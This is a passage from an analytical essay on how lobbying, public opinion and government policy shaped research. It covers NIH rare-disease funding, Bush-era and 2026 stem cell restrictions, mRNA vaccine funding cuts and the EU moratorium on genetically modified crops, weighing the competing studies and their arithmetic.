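In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat compared lobbying by patient groups with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Congress does not usually tell NIH how much to spend on a disease, but it can add a "soft earmark", a passage in the report accompanying a budget bill that urges NIH to study one. When groups spent more on lobbying for a disease, more of these passages tended to appear the next year.

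NIH then seemed to respond through its calls for research on particular subjects, although most of its money goes to projects that scientists propose on their own initiative. Earmarks predicted more money through these calls in the following year. Hegde and Sampat found a smaller link for the scientists' own proposals, which they could not distinguish from chance. This makes it less likely that a medical breakthrough prompted both the lobbying and the grants, because a breakthrough would probably have led scientists to send in more proposals of their own as well.

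The total effect of lobbying was modest. *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, a summary from Hegde's university, NYU Stern, puts it at 3–15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. This form of influence also depends on NIH continuing to publish funding announcements. *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* reports that their number fell from 756 to 14 in two years. If so, patient groups have lost most of the means of influence that Hegde and Sampat identified.

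These results provide very little evidence about general public opinion. Most people have never heard of most of the 955 diseases, so no poll could have guided Congress. A few dozen organisations did the lobbying. Like residents near a proposed power station, they are a minority with intense views, but they lobby for research rather than against a project.

Disease groups may have distorted research funding, but their lobbyists may also have told Congress something useful about where research could succeed. Groups lobbied more for diseases that killed more people, and their lobbying was more closely linked to extra NIH money when the science was promising. Hegde and Sampat counted scientific advances like the 1999 discovery of the gene behind Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development.

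But some patients are better able to organise than others. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that Rachel Kahn Best compared 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007 and found that those with strong advocacy groups received millions of dollars more for research than those with weaker ones. In a press release quoted by Healio (2012), Best said that lung cancer and liver disease lose out because of stigma, and pancreatic cancer because many patients die before they can tell their stories. How fast research on a disease advances relative to others can thus depend on how long patients live and how much sympathy they attract. NIH's budget was growing quickly in those years, so one disease could gain without another losing much. With a flat budget, more of any gain would come at the expense of other diseases. Both studies measured funding, which may or may not have led to better treatments.

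### A substitute that people can pick out

In each of these cases, people could demand something specific. Buyers can tell an electric car from a petrol one and a pump spray from an aerosol, and NIH can name a disease in a call for proposals. The better alternative was also either already on sale or close enough to being ready that research looked worthwhile.

CFCs are the best evidence that this matters, because the same fear of the same chemicals led to different results for spray cans and refrigerators. Shoppers could easily give up spray cans. The head of the Food and Drug Administration thought such sprays offered "negligible benefit", according to Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the government's 1978 assessment of the ban. Few people would give up their refrigerator, and they had no safer model to buy. But refrigerators last for years, so a boycott would have been slow to hurt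 the manufacturers in any case.

Even with spray cans, buyers could not always tell which product was safe, because an aerosol that uses a hydrocarbon looks much like one that uses CFCs. New York State required labels on cans containing CFCs, but many shoppers seem to have avoided aerosols altogether. A packaging consultant quoted by Healthcare Packaging said that the scare cut the American aerosol market by a third. The consultant added that 26 years after CFCs were removed from the cans, many customers thought aerosols still contained them and felt guilty about buying the cans.

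## Public research money: embryonic stem cells and mRNA vaccines

In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. American scientists could still pursue research the government wouldn't fund, but they had to find money elsewhere. Several teams have since measured what happened to the field, and they disagree about whether American research fell behind.

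### What Bush restricted

Embryonic stem cells can copy themselves indefinitely and turn into any of the body's roughly 200 cell types, whereas adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, can produce only some types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Doctors hoped to use them to replace cells that patients lose to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injuries. But obtaining them meant destroying an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment, and opponents regard this as taking a human life. A laboratory can grow a "line" of cells from one embryo and keep it dividing for years, so most experiments do not destroy any more embryos.

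In 1995 Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and Thomson relied on money from a biotechnology company, Geron. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that NIH could pay for research on existing lines. NIH had not yet made any grants when Bush took office and put the applications on hold. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that NIH could fund work on existing lines, but not on any created later. States, companies and charities could still fund any embryonic stem cell research.

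Bush's rule therefore released the first federal money for this research. Scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more. According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), by 2008 NIH was spending $88 million a year on human embryonic stem cells, out of $938 million for all stem cell research. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them much less useful for treating patients. A laboratory that studied newer lines with private money also had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded research.

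### Where the rule parted from majority opinion

Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research* reports that in 2001, 55% of Americans wanted the government to fund research on stem cells from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard. Bush refused to fund research on stem cells from any embryo destroyed after his speech, yet 60% approved of his decision a few days later. Among those who disapproved, more thought his limits were too loose (19% of all adults) than too strict (12%). Only 12% were following the debate very closely, so many of these answers were probably not firm. The following year, Pew Research Center found that just 43% backed federal funding.

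Opinion then moved away from the rule. Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* shows that in October 2004, 55% wanted the government to ease or remove the limits, followed by 53% in 2005, 60% in 2007 and 52% in February 2009. Asked separately whether medical research using these cells was morally acceptable, 52% said yes in 2002 and 64% in 2007. Polls that asked people to weigh new cures against the lives of embryos showed less of a trend. On that question, Pew Research Center (2008) found that support for the research peaked at 57% in July 2005 and was 51% two years later.

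From about 2004, the rule went against the majority view. Congress passed a bill to loosen it in 2006, but Bush vetoed the bill, and the limits stayed until Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009. Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion* predicted that Bush might not suffer much for the veto, because few people cared strongly. It cites a 2005 survey in which 58% favoured the research and 31% opposed it. More than half of the opponents felt strongly, compared with slightly less than half of the supporters. This small difference mattered less than the president's veto, because it would hardly have saved the rule if a simple majority in Congress could have overturned it.

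### The case that American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate how much research the United States would have produced without the rule. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had listed in a June 2001 report to the Bush administration. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited these 16 and sorted them by whether the main contact author worked in the United States.

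A fall in the American share could simply have meant that other countries were catching up in biology. To allow for this, they did the same for about 50 important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered that field in 1998 too, but it caused no controversy. Scientists told them that laboratories did not use both methods, so few researchers could have moved from one field to the other. The estimate is a form of difference-in-differences, and in simplified terms it is

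effect = (change in US ÷ rest of world, stem cells) ÷ (change in US ÷ rest of world, RNA interference)

where each change is the ratio after 2000 divided by the ratio before. A result of 1 would mean that American stem cell research had kept pace. The actual result for 2002–2003 was about 0.41, or 59% less American follow-on work than expected. For 2004–2007 the shortfall was 29%, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level. They put the overall shortfall at 35–40%.

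The rule changed who did the research as well as how much was done. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but those at other institutions did not. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Few other universities could have done that or afforded a separate laboratory for privately funded work. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, probably because those colleagues could supply money and newer cell lines.

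However, American output was already 51% below expectation in 2001, which is hard to attribute to Bush's rule because he did not announce it until August and a paper usually appears at least six months after the project begins. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. That might explain a fall late in 2001, but it is less convincing for papers published that spring, since work on them would have started while Clinton was president and NIH was preparing to fund the field.

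### The case that it kept up

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted papers instead of citations. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, 34% of them with American contributors. The American share was also 34% for RNA interference and slightly lower for other stem cell research. They concluded that the rule had no significant overall effect.

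Countries that restricted the research itself, often by law, did much worse. Vakili and colleagues sorted countries into "constrained" ones, such as Germany, Japan, France and Italy, and "flexible" ones, such as Britain, China, Israel and South Korea.

| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | RNA interference | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 37% | 43% |
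| Constrained countries | 11% | 25% | 28% |

Constrained countries' share was less than half their share in the other two fields. It makes sense that bans did more damage than a limit on one source of money, because a scientist can't get around a ban by finding a rich donor. Part of the gap may also reflect the values behind the bans, since researchers in those countries may have been less keen on the work to begin with.

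### How both can be right

Timing explains most of the disagreement. Furman and colleagues found the largest loss in 2001–2003, when the field was tiny. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total, so even a severe early setback would barely change the American share for the whole period. Suppose 14 of the 42 papers were American and there would have been 34 American papers without the rule, as a 59% shortfall roughly implies. Adding the missing 20 would raise the American share for the whole period from 34% to about 35%.

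The two teams also measured different things. A paper can cite Thomson's work without using any embryonic cells, as a review or a study of mouse cells might. The 16 core papers drew an average of about 32 citations a year each, so many of the citing papers were probably of this kind. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, report an earlier suggestion that the result depends on which papers are counted. American performance seems to decline if the count covers papers that cite Thomson, but to hold up if it covers papers that create or use the cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found no fall in the American contribution over the decade.

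Small choices in how embryonic stem cell papers are counted can change the US share. Moon and Cho found 993 papers up to 2008 and attributed 30% of them to the United States. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* covers 989 papers from the same years and attributes 41% to the United States.

The United States may have lost ground in embryonic stem cell research even though its share of papers was 34%, the same as in RNA interference. Constrained countries had a smaller share in stem cells than in RNA interference, and flexible countries made up the difference while the United States did not. For every paper from the flexible countries, the United States published 0.92 on RNA interference (34 ÷ 37) but only 0.63 on embryonic stem cells (34 ÷ 54). By that comparison, American stem cell research was about 30% smaller than expected, which is close to what Furman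 and colleagues found.

With other stem cell research as the baseline, the same calculation gives a shortfall of only 7%. But American researchers who gave up on embryonic cells could easily switch to adult or animal ones, so the rule may have affected that field too, which is why Furman and colleagues rejected it as their main comparison. The 30% estimate depends on the flexible countries being unaffected, but some of them may have expanded their research because the Americans were doing less.

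Most of this evidence fits a temporary loss of a third or more in the early 2000s, followed by a recovery. The size of any lasting loss is much less certain.

### New lines and old ones

Bush had cut off federal money only for work on new lines, where the evidence of harm is clearer by one measure. Moon and Cho found that the American share of papers on deriving lines from embryos fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while its share of papers on turning stem cells into other types of cell rose from 25% to 32%. China, South Korea and Britain increased their shares of the derivation papers over the same years.

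These percentages correspond to very few papers, about 2 in 8 before the rule and 5 in 36 after it, so one more American paper at the start would have made the drop look much steeper. The American share for the whole of 1998–2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered after 2005. Still, the rule should have affected derivation most, and the timing of the drop fits that.

American scientists could keep up in the rest of the field partly because they did not need many new lines. California's stem cell agency provides a test, since one of its purposes was to let researchers use lines that NIH would not fund. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* covers 185 embryonic stem cell studies published in 2008–2011 that the agency helped to fund. It reports that 92% of them used at least one of the older lines that NIH had approved under Bush. Researchers may simply have preferred cells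 that others had already studied thoroughly. Or the rule may have steered them to the old lines early on, and they then had too many results from those lines to switch.

### Where the work went

California's voters had created the agency in November 2004 by passing Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. The vote is an unusually direct case of public opinion speeding up research. Legislatures or governors in several other states followed. According to Vakili and colleagues, the states were providing $250 million a year by 2007, more than NIH spent on these cells.

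Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding stem cell research in 2005–2006 with states that never did. Research output followed similar trends in both groups until about 2007, then rose quickly in the funded states and fell in the others. California eventually produced 30% of American papers in the field. The funded states already had strong universities and might have pulled ahead anyway, but the gap opened soon after the funding began.

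State money can't explain the start of the recovery, however. Furman and colleagues found that American research had begun to rebound in 2004, but the first state grants for research projects came in December 2005, from New Jersey. Private donors and foreign partners probably mattered more at that point. Almost 30% of the American papers in the study by Vakili and colleagues had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, Americans in this field worked with scientists from flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those from constrained ones. In the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5.

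Some work also moved abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews that Dominique McMahon conducted in China, India and Brazil, in which several people said that American reluctance had made stem cells a strategic field to enter. Because of this shift, the world lost much less research than the United States did, and it may have lost hardly any.

Companies seem to have been slower to adapt. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, followed 633 corporate projects in many countries that aimed to develop treatments from living cells between 1989 and 2013. After Bush's decision, American firms started fewer projects, and more of those they started failed. Benda (2019), in *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, a summary from Jong's university, adds that firms elsewhere saw no such fall and that American numbers rose again after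 Obama lifted the limits. Huang and Jong suggest that public research gives companies ideas and staff, and gives investors confidence that someone will solve the scientific problems that come up later.

Huang and Jong's result covers all cell therapy, but most stem cell research did not involve embryos. Even in 2012, embryonic cells received only about a tenth of NIH's stem cell money. Either Bush's decision frightened investors away from related work he had not restricted, as Huang and Jong believe, or something else depressed American biotechnology in those years. Comparing American firms with foreign ones rules out worldwide causes, but not American ones such as a shortage of venture capital.

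### Did the controversy speed up the rival?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. They did the same with human cells the next year. These "induced pluripotent" stem cells can become almost any type of cell, and making them does not require destroying an embryo, so they were an obvious rival to embryonic stem cells.

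Yamanaka has said that the ethical problem was part of his motive. He told the New York Times in 2007 that he had once looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's clinic, thought of his daughters and decided that there had to be another way. He set this goal for his laboratory around the end of 1999, before Bush was president, so the American rule can't have prompted it. But unease about embryos predated the rule and extended beyond the United States. Japan was one of the constrained countries, with 4% of papers on human embryonic stem cells and 9% of those on other stem cells, so a Japanese biologist had more reason than most to look for an alternative.

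Still, somebody would probably have made the discovery without the controversy. John Gurdon had shown in 1962 that the nucleus of a specialised frog cell could produce a whole tadpole, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 extended the idea to mammals. Both results implied that an adult cell could return to an embryonic state. Thomson's group reprogrammed human cells independently, with a partly different set of genes, and published on the same day as Yamanaka. Researchers also had a medical reason to try, because induced cells made from a patient's own body should carry less risk of immune rejection. The controversy may have brought the discovery forward by a few years at most, but nobody has measured this effect.

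Restricting embryonic stem cell research could also have delayed its rival, induced pluripotent stem cells. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes largely because they were active in embryonic stem cells, and scientists needed to know how embryonic cells behave to tell whether the reprogrammed cells were a good copy. If every country had banned embryonic research in 1998, human induced pluripotent stem cells might have arrived later.

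Publication counts do not show how stem cell research would have developed if embryos had never been controversial. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* attributes a rapid rise in papers after 2007 to the reprogramming discoveries. *Standardization of Cell Culture Conditions and Routine Genomic Screening* reports a combined total for human embryonic and induced pluripotent stem cells of 134 papers in 1998, 1,187 in 2007 and 4,130 in 2021. Annual output therefore grew by an average of about 117 papers a year before 2007 and about 210 a year afterwards. In percentage terms, growth slowed from roughly 27% a year to 9%, as one would expect of a field that was no longer new.

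Both technologies have now reached patients. Jun Takahashi, another Kyoto researcher, won a prize in September 2026 for a Parkinson's disease treatment made from induced cells. Gladstone Institutes' *The 2026 Ogawa-Yamanaka Stem Cell Prize Awarded to Jun Takahashi* describes the treatment as clinically approved. Treatments from embryonic cells are in the last stage of trials for Parkinson's, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy, according to the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR).

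### The restrictions of 2026

Officials have since cited the success of the alternatives as a reason to restrict research on fetal tissue and embryonic stem cells. On 22 January 2026, NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions (NIH, 2026). It had supported only 77 such projects in the 2024 fiscal year, and officials said that newer methods, such as miniature organs grown from cells, could replace the tissue. The next day NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it asked the public which research still needed these cells. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spoke of moving beyond practices that were becoming obsolete.

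The pause is much milder than Bush's rule. Scientists can keep using NIH money to study the 503 lines already on its list, more than 200 of which carry mutations that cause disease. Applications had been falling, and NIH had added its last line in December 2023. NIH also says its support for embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while support for induced cells has grown. This is some evidence that induced cells were winning on their merits before the pause, although researchers who remember the Bush years might have chosen them partly to avoid political trouble.

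ISSCR replied in April that induced cells do not replace embryonic ones, because scientists still use embryonic cells as the standard for checking induced cells. It also warned that an unstable policy could endanger treatments already in trials. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic groups also wrote to NIH to defend what they regard as human dignity.

The pause did not follow a surge in public disapproval. In May 2025, 63% of Americans told Gallup that embryonic stem cell research was morally acceptable and 29% called it wrong. A year later the figures were 59% and 29%, and the share with no opinion had risen. As in 2006, a majority accepted the research while officials sided with the minority. Hardly any new lines were waiting for approval, so the pause will probably have little effect on research unless NIH later restricts existing lines.

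### mRNA vaccines

Kennedy's department had already made a much larger change to vaccine funding. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus itself. Manufacturers can redesign the vaccine quickly when the virus changes. An older rival is the whole-virus vaccine, which manufacturers make by growing the virus and then killing it, usually with a chemical.

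In May 2025 the department cancelled awards worth $766 million to the drug company Moderna for mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. That month it also launched Generation Gold Standard, a programme to develop whole-virus vaccines, with a reported budget of $500 million. On 5 August Kennedy announced that BARDA, the federal agency that pays for defences against pandemics, would wind down another 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He said the agency would favour other approaches, including whole-virus vaccines. A few late-stage projects could finish, and the decision did not cover other uses of mRNA.

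Bush held back embryonic stem cell research without putting much money into a substitute. Within a few months, Kennedy both cut funding for mRNA vaccines and increased it for a rival technology, which should affect the relative pace of the two more than Bush's policy did. It is too early to see this effect in papers or patents.

Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against upper airway infections. They do protect poorly against mild infection after some months, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death from covid. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the Washington Post that the technology had failed to earn the public's trust, and that a vaccine can't protect people who refuse it.

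In a survey by the health research group KFF in spring 2025, only a little over half of American adults were confident that covid vaccines were safe, compared with about three-quarters for flu vaccines. Fewer than a quarter had taken the latest covid vaccine. But people can distrust a product, or see no need for another dose, without wanting the government to stop research on the method behind it. Even in conservative Montana, the House of Representatives voted down a bill to ban mRNA vaccines in February 2025.

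The dates also suggest that officials mattered more than the public. The Biden administration had awarded Moderna $590 million of the $766 million in January 2025, and Kennedy's department cancelled the award four months later. Public trust in the vaccines had been low for years and can't have changed much in that time, but the administration had changed. Kennedy had petitioned regulators to withdraw the covid vaccines in 2021. A different health secretary facing the same public opinion would probably have kept most of the projects. Low trust may have made the cuts less risky politically. Voters had also chosen the president who appointed Kennedy, though few of them can have had pandemic flu contracts in mind.

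Other funders have replaced some of the money. In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemics, agreed to put up to about $54 million, or 7% of the funding Moderna had lost, into a late-stage trial of the company's pandemic flu vaccine. Stem cell scientists found new backers within about three years, but a few million dollars could keep a cell laboratory running, far less than a late-stage vaccine trial costs. Governments are also the main customers for a pandemic vaccine before a pandemic starts.

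## Market refusal and halted approvals: genetically modified crops

A company has little reason to keep funding research on a product if it doubts that regulators will let it sell the result. The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and 2004, while farmers in the United States planted GM crops on tens of millions of hectares. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001.

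To make a GM crop, scientists add genes, often from another species, to a plant. Most early GM crops had farm traits, which make a crop easier or cheaper to grow. Herbicide-tolerant soya, for example, survives a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field, and insect-resistant maize produces its own insecticide. Quality traits change the product itself, for example its nutrients, starch or how fast it ripens.

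### How Europeans turned against GM food

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Later that year the first American GM soya reached Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, the social psychologist Gaskell (2000) suggests that BSE and other food scares had made people more sensitive about what they ate. He considers their crucial concern to be the lack of labels, which left them unable to choose whether to eat GM food.

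Supermarkets then made the public more suspicious. A small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that its products would contain no GM ingredients. Its competitors followed, mainly to protect their sales. People in Gaskell's focus groups concluded that they had been eating something unsafe for years without being told.

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked people in 1996 and 1999 whether several uses of biotechnology were useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell counted as opponents those who called a use risky, useless and unacceptable and did not want to encourage it. Supporters gave the reverse answers, though some of them accepted that there were risks. Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share who opposed GM food rose from 39% to 53%. The figures for the whole sample look different:

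| Share of all respondents | Supporters, 1996 | Supporters, 1999 | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | 32% | 21% | 20% | 24% |
| GM crops | 46% | 30% | 12% | 15% |
| Medicines from GM bacteria | 59% | 43% | 6% | 6% |

Most of the change came from people who stopped being clear supporters, and only a few became clear opponents. Medicines also lost supporters but gained no opponents.

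### The halt on approvals

EU law gave opponents of GM crops a strong way to block approvals. A company applied to one country, and if that country was in favour, all the others could object. Every GM crop that companies submitted in the 1990s drew concerns from at least one country, according to *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004). The last approval came in October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing GM ingredients. People usually call this a "de facto" moratorium because no law imposed it.

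The public in the five governments' countries was unusually hostile to GM food. In Gaskell's figures for 1999, an average of 66% of people with a clear position in those countries opposed it, compared with 46% in the other ten members. But the survey took place five months after the ministers' agreement, and politicians or campaigners may have caused some of the hostility. Greeks were among the more supportive Europeans in 1996 but the least supportive by 1999, and Gaskell thinks an intensive national campaign may have caused the change.

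### What happened to field trials

Companies could still apply to run field trials during the halt. But a GM crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and companies run field trials largely to gather the evidence that regulators want before allowing sales. Suppose a set of trials costs €1 million and an approved crop would earn €10 million. With a 50% chance of approval, the company can expect to earn €5 million on average and will run the trials. With a 5% chance, it can expect only €500,000 and will cancel them.

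The best-known figures come from a 2003 review for the European Commission by Karine Lheureux and colleagues. The review recorded 254 field trial applications in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a Nature Biotechnology article by Peter Mitchell copied by the campaign group GMWatch. American notifications numbered 900 to 1,100 a year. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) confirms the 2001 figure and the 76% fall from 1998.

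If American numbers were the same in 2001 as in 1998, the relative pace of European trials was

(61 ÷ 254) ÷ 1 = 0.24

If American notifications had gone from one end of their range to the other, the ratio of European to American trials would have fallen to between 20% and 29% of its earlier level. Europe therefore lost about three-quarters of its trials relative to the United States.

The United States required a new notification every year, while a European one could cover several years, so comparing 61 with 1,000 is misleading. This difference does not affect the relative pace unless European trials changed in length.

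European trials seem to have become longer. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) puts the average European notification at about 3.8 years, compared with 2.6 years in the earlier review. It also shows a partial recovery. European notifications rose from 56 in 2002 to 111 in 2007, although 31 of the 111 came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, while American notifications fell from 1,141 to 867. If there were about 1,000 American notifications in 1998, the relative pace from 1998 to 2007 was about 0.5, or about 0.7 after adjusting for longer European trials, so by this measure much of the damage was temporary.

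Some of the trials Europe lost may have moved to the United States, which would make the American total a poor baseline. But Europe lost 193 notifications a year between 1998 and 2001. At 2.6 years each, they would have added about 500 notifications a year to the American total, which varied by about 200. Unless American trials would otherwise have fallen steeply, most of the lost trials went elsewhere or never took place.

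Companies moved some research abroad. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on innovation in genomics in Edinburgh, told Mitchell that early-stage work was starting to leave Europe and that multinational companies would probably not keep their research headquarters there if they saw no European market. The German chemical company BASF later relocated research on GM crops, a move GMWatch attributes to protests.

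### Why companies cancelled their projects

The 2003 review also surveyed organisations that worked on GM crops. Of 165 that replied, 39% had cancelled at least one project in the previous four years. Menrad breaks the answers down:

| Type of organisation | Number that replied | Share that had cancelled a project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 68% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 55% |
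| Universities | 44 | 25% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 22% |

Mitchell reports that the most common reason for cancelling projects was the unclear legal situation, followed by low public acceptance and then the uncertain market. *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, reports that about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason. Universities and public institutes more often mentioned a lack of money and doubts about whether a project would work. Companies routinely cancel projects, and without a comparison group the survey can't show how many of these they would have dropped anyway.

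The ranking is weak evidence that the law mattered more than the public did. The legal situation was unclear because governments had stopped approving crops and were rewriting the rules, at least partly in response to public hostility. The second and third reasons also concern the public directly. The gap between the reasons is small too. Menrad reports that between 16% and 21% of respondents gave each of the regulatory and market reasons, a difference of about eight organisations.

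The recovery in trial notifications after 2002 is better evidence that the law itself had an effect. New rules on GM releases came into force in October 2002, and the halt ended in 2004. Notifications roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, even though support for GM food among people with an opinion fell between 2002 and 2005 in 13 of the 15 countries that had been EU members before 2004. It fell from 52% to 27% in the Netherlands and from 40% to 22% in Germany. Companies apparently responded more to the prospect of approval than to public opinion.

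The EU's halt on approving GM crops applied to every member state, but the number of trials rose in Spain. Spain received about 17 trial notifications a year up to early 2002 and about 31 a year under the new rules up to 2007. In France, Italy and Britain together, the number fell from about 95 a year to 16. Public opinion may explain part of this difference. In 1999, 30% of Spaniards with a clear position opposed GM food, compared with 51% of Italians, 53% of Britons and 65% of the French. But Spanish farmers had also been growing an insect-resistant GM maize since 1998, which the EU had approved before the halt, so companies there had customers. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference was due to opinion.

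Some opponents attacked field trials directly. French protesters destroyed 19 of the 56 that researchers planted in 2003. The Commission's later study suggests that small companies found such losses harder to absorb than large ones.

### The crops that shoppers might have wanted

Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett traced 558 innovations in quality traits for a 2009 article in Nature Biotechnology. According to UC Davis' summary, *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, many breakthroughs in fruit ripening and flower colour dated from the 1980s. Work on such traits levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although the researchers had expected it to grow in the 1990s as products reached the market. Farm traits, by contrast, went through development relatively quickly. Zilberman linked the decline to the European halt and its effects on regulators in other countries.

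Gaskell had found that people who saw a clear benefit in biotechnology would tolerate some risk. He called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods, because a shopper gains little from soya that is easier to weed. Bennett said the industry had hoped that quality traits would change public attitudes by benefiting consumers directly. If Graff and colleagues are right, the backlash against crops designed for farmers helped to stop the crops most likely to win over consumers. Zilberman said governments had mostly been trying to control the risks of the early pest-control crops.

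The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, partly funded this study, and the industry had an interest in blaming regulation. But data from the Commission's database show a similar pattern. Quality traits made up 39% of GM plant projects in European laboratories and only 12% of the 61 field-trial notifications in the EU in 2001, or about seven.

A potato with altered starch for industrial use entered the European approval system in 1996, but the EU did not approve it for growing until 2010. In September 2003, it was the only quality crop among the 23 pending applications.

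The halt can't explain the whole decline. In Europe, the share of trials devoted to quality traits had been falling since the mid-1990s, before the halt began. In the United States, the share for food and industrial traits fell from about 30% in 1995 to 17% in 2001, although regulators there kept approving crops. Europe could still have influenced American companies, because farmers do not want to grow what their customers will refuse. In 2004 Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, gave up its herbicide-resistant wheat after objections from importing countries and from American growers who feared for their exports. Foreign opinion therefore had some effect in the United States too, so comparing European and American trials may understate the effect of the backlash.

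### Patents, mergers, weak products and costs

Patents probably did not cause the gap between Europe and the United States. Companies could patent GM crop varieties in the United States but not in Europe, so patents should have obstructed American research more. Few organisations in the 2003 survey gave intellectual property as a reason for cancelling a project.

The seed industry was also consolidating. *Transgenic Seed Platforms* (Moss, 2009) describes how American regional seed companies gradually disappeared as Monsanto and others bought up the market and built "strongholds of patented technology". These mergers might help explain the loss of quality traits in both Europe and the United States, though not why trials fell in Europe and not in the United States. Large companies put 73% of their European trials into maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet. Small and medium-sized companies looked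 for niche products, and changes to nutrients or ingredients made up 16% of their traits, nearly twice the share at large companies. Some of these projects probably ended when small companies closed or were sold.

Many quality crops may simply have been poor products. Conventional breeders had already produced crops with some of the same traits, but these remained rare because they were expensive to grow. A farmer also has to keep such a crop separate from ordinary grain all the way to the factory, or nobody will pay extra for it. These problems existed in both Europe and America and probably account for much of the American decline.

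High approval costs hurt minor crops most. If testing and approval cost €10 million and farmers will pay an extra €20 a hectare each year for ten years, the company needs 50,000 hectares to break even. A new maize might reach that area, but a new tomato probably would not. European data from after 2001 fit this explanation. Maize rose from 26% of notifications in 1991–2001 to 57% in 2001–2007. Large companies submitted about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, as universities and public institutes dropped out. But public opinion partly caused these costs, since distrust led to the stricter rules.

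### The same science in medicine

Medical biotechnology, which includes using bacteria with an inserted human gene to produce insulin, shares many of its methods with GM crops. Europeans continued to view it favourably. In 2002, 44% of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve their lives and 17% did not, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*, but most did not support its use in food and farming.

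Research followed the same division. Menrad cites a study of scientific papers from EU countries by Thomas Reiss and Iciar Dominguez Lacasa, in which plant biotechnology was the only one of seven branches of biotechnology to lose significant ground between 1995–1996 and 1999–2000. A general problem with European science or with genetic engineering is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, most of these papers came out before the halt could have affected them. Menrad suggests that the law had already become unclear in the late 1990s, but scientists may also have left for other reasons, such as better prospects in medicine. Drug companies can also charge far more for a successful product than seed companies can, so they have more reason to persist through a difficult approval.

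Some researchers engineer plants to produce medicines, a practice known as molecular farming. The public's approval of medical uses apparently did not help these plants through the European system for GM crops. They made up 11% of GM plant projects in European laboratories, but the EU received only 16 notifications to grow them outdoors between 1991 and 2001, less than 1% of the total. American regulators issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002, most for trials after 1998. But the European projects were mostly at an early stage, so some may not have been ready for the field.

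### Breeding without foreign genes

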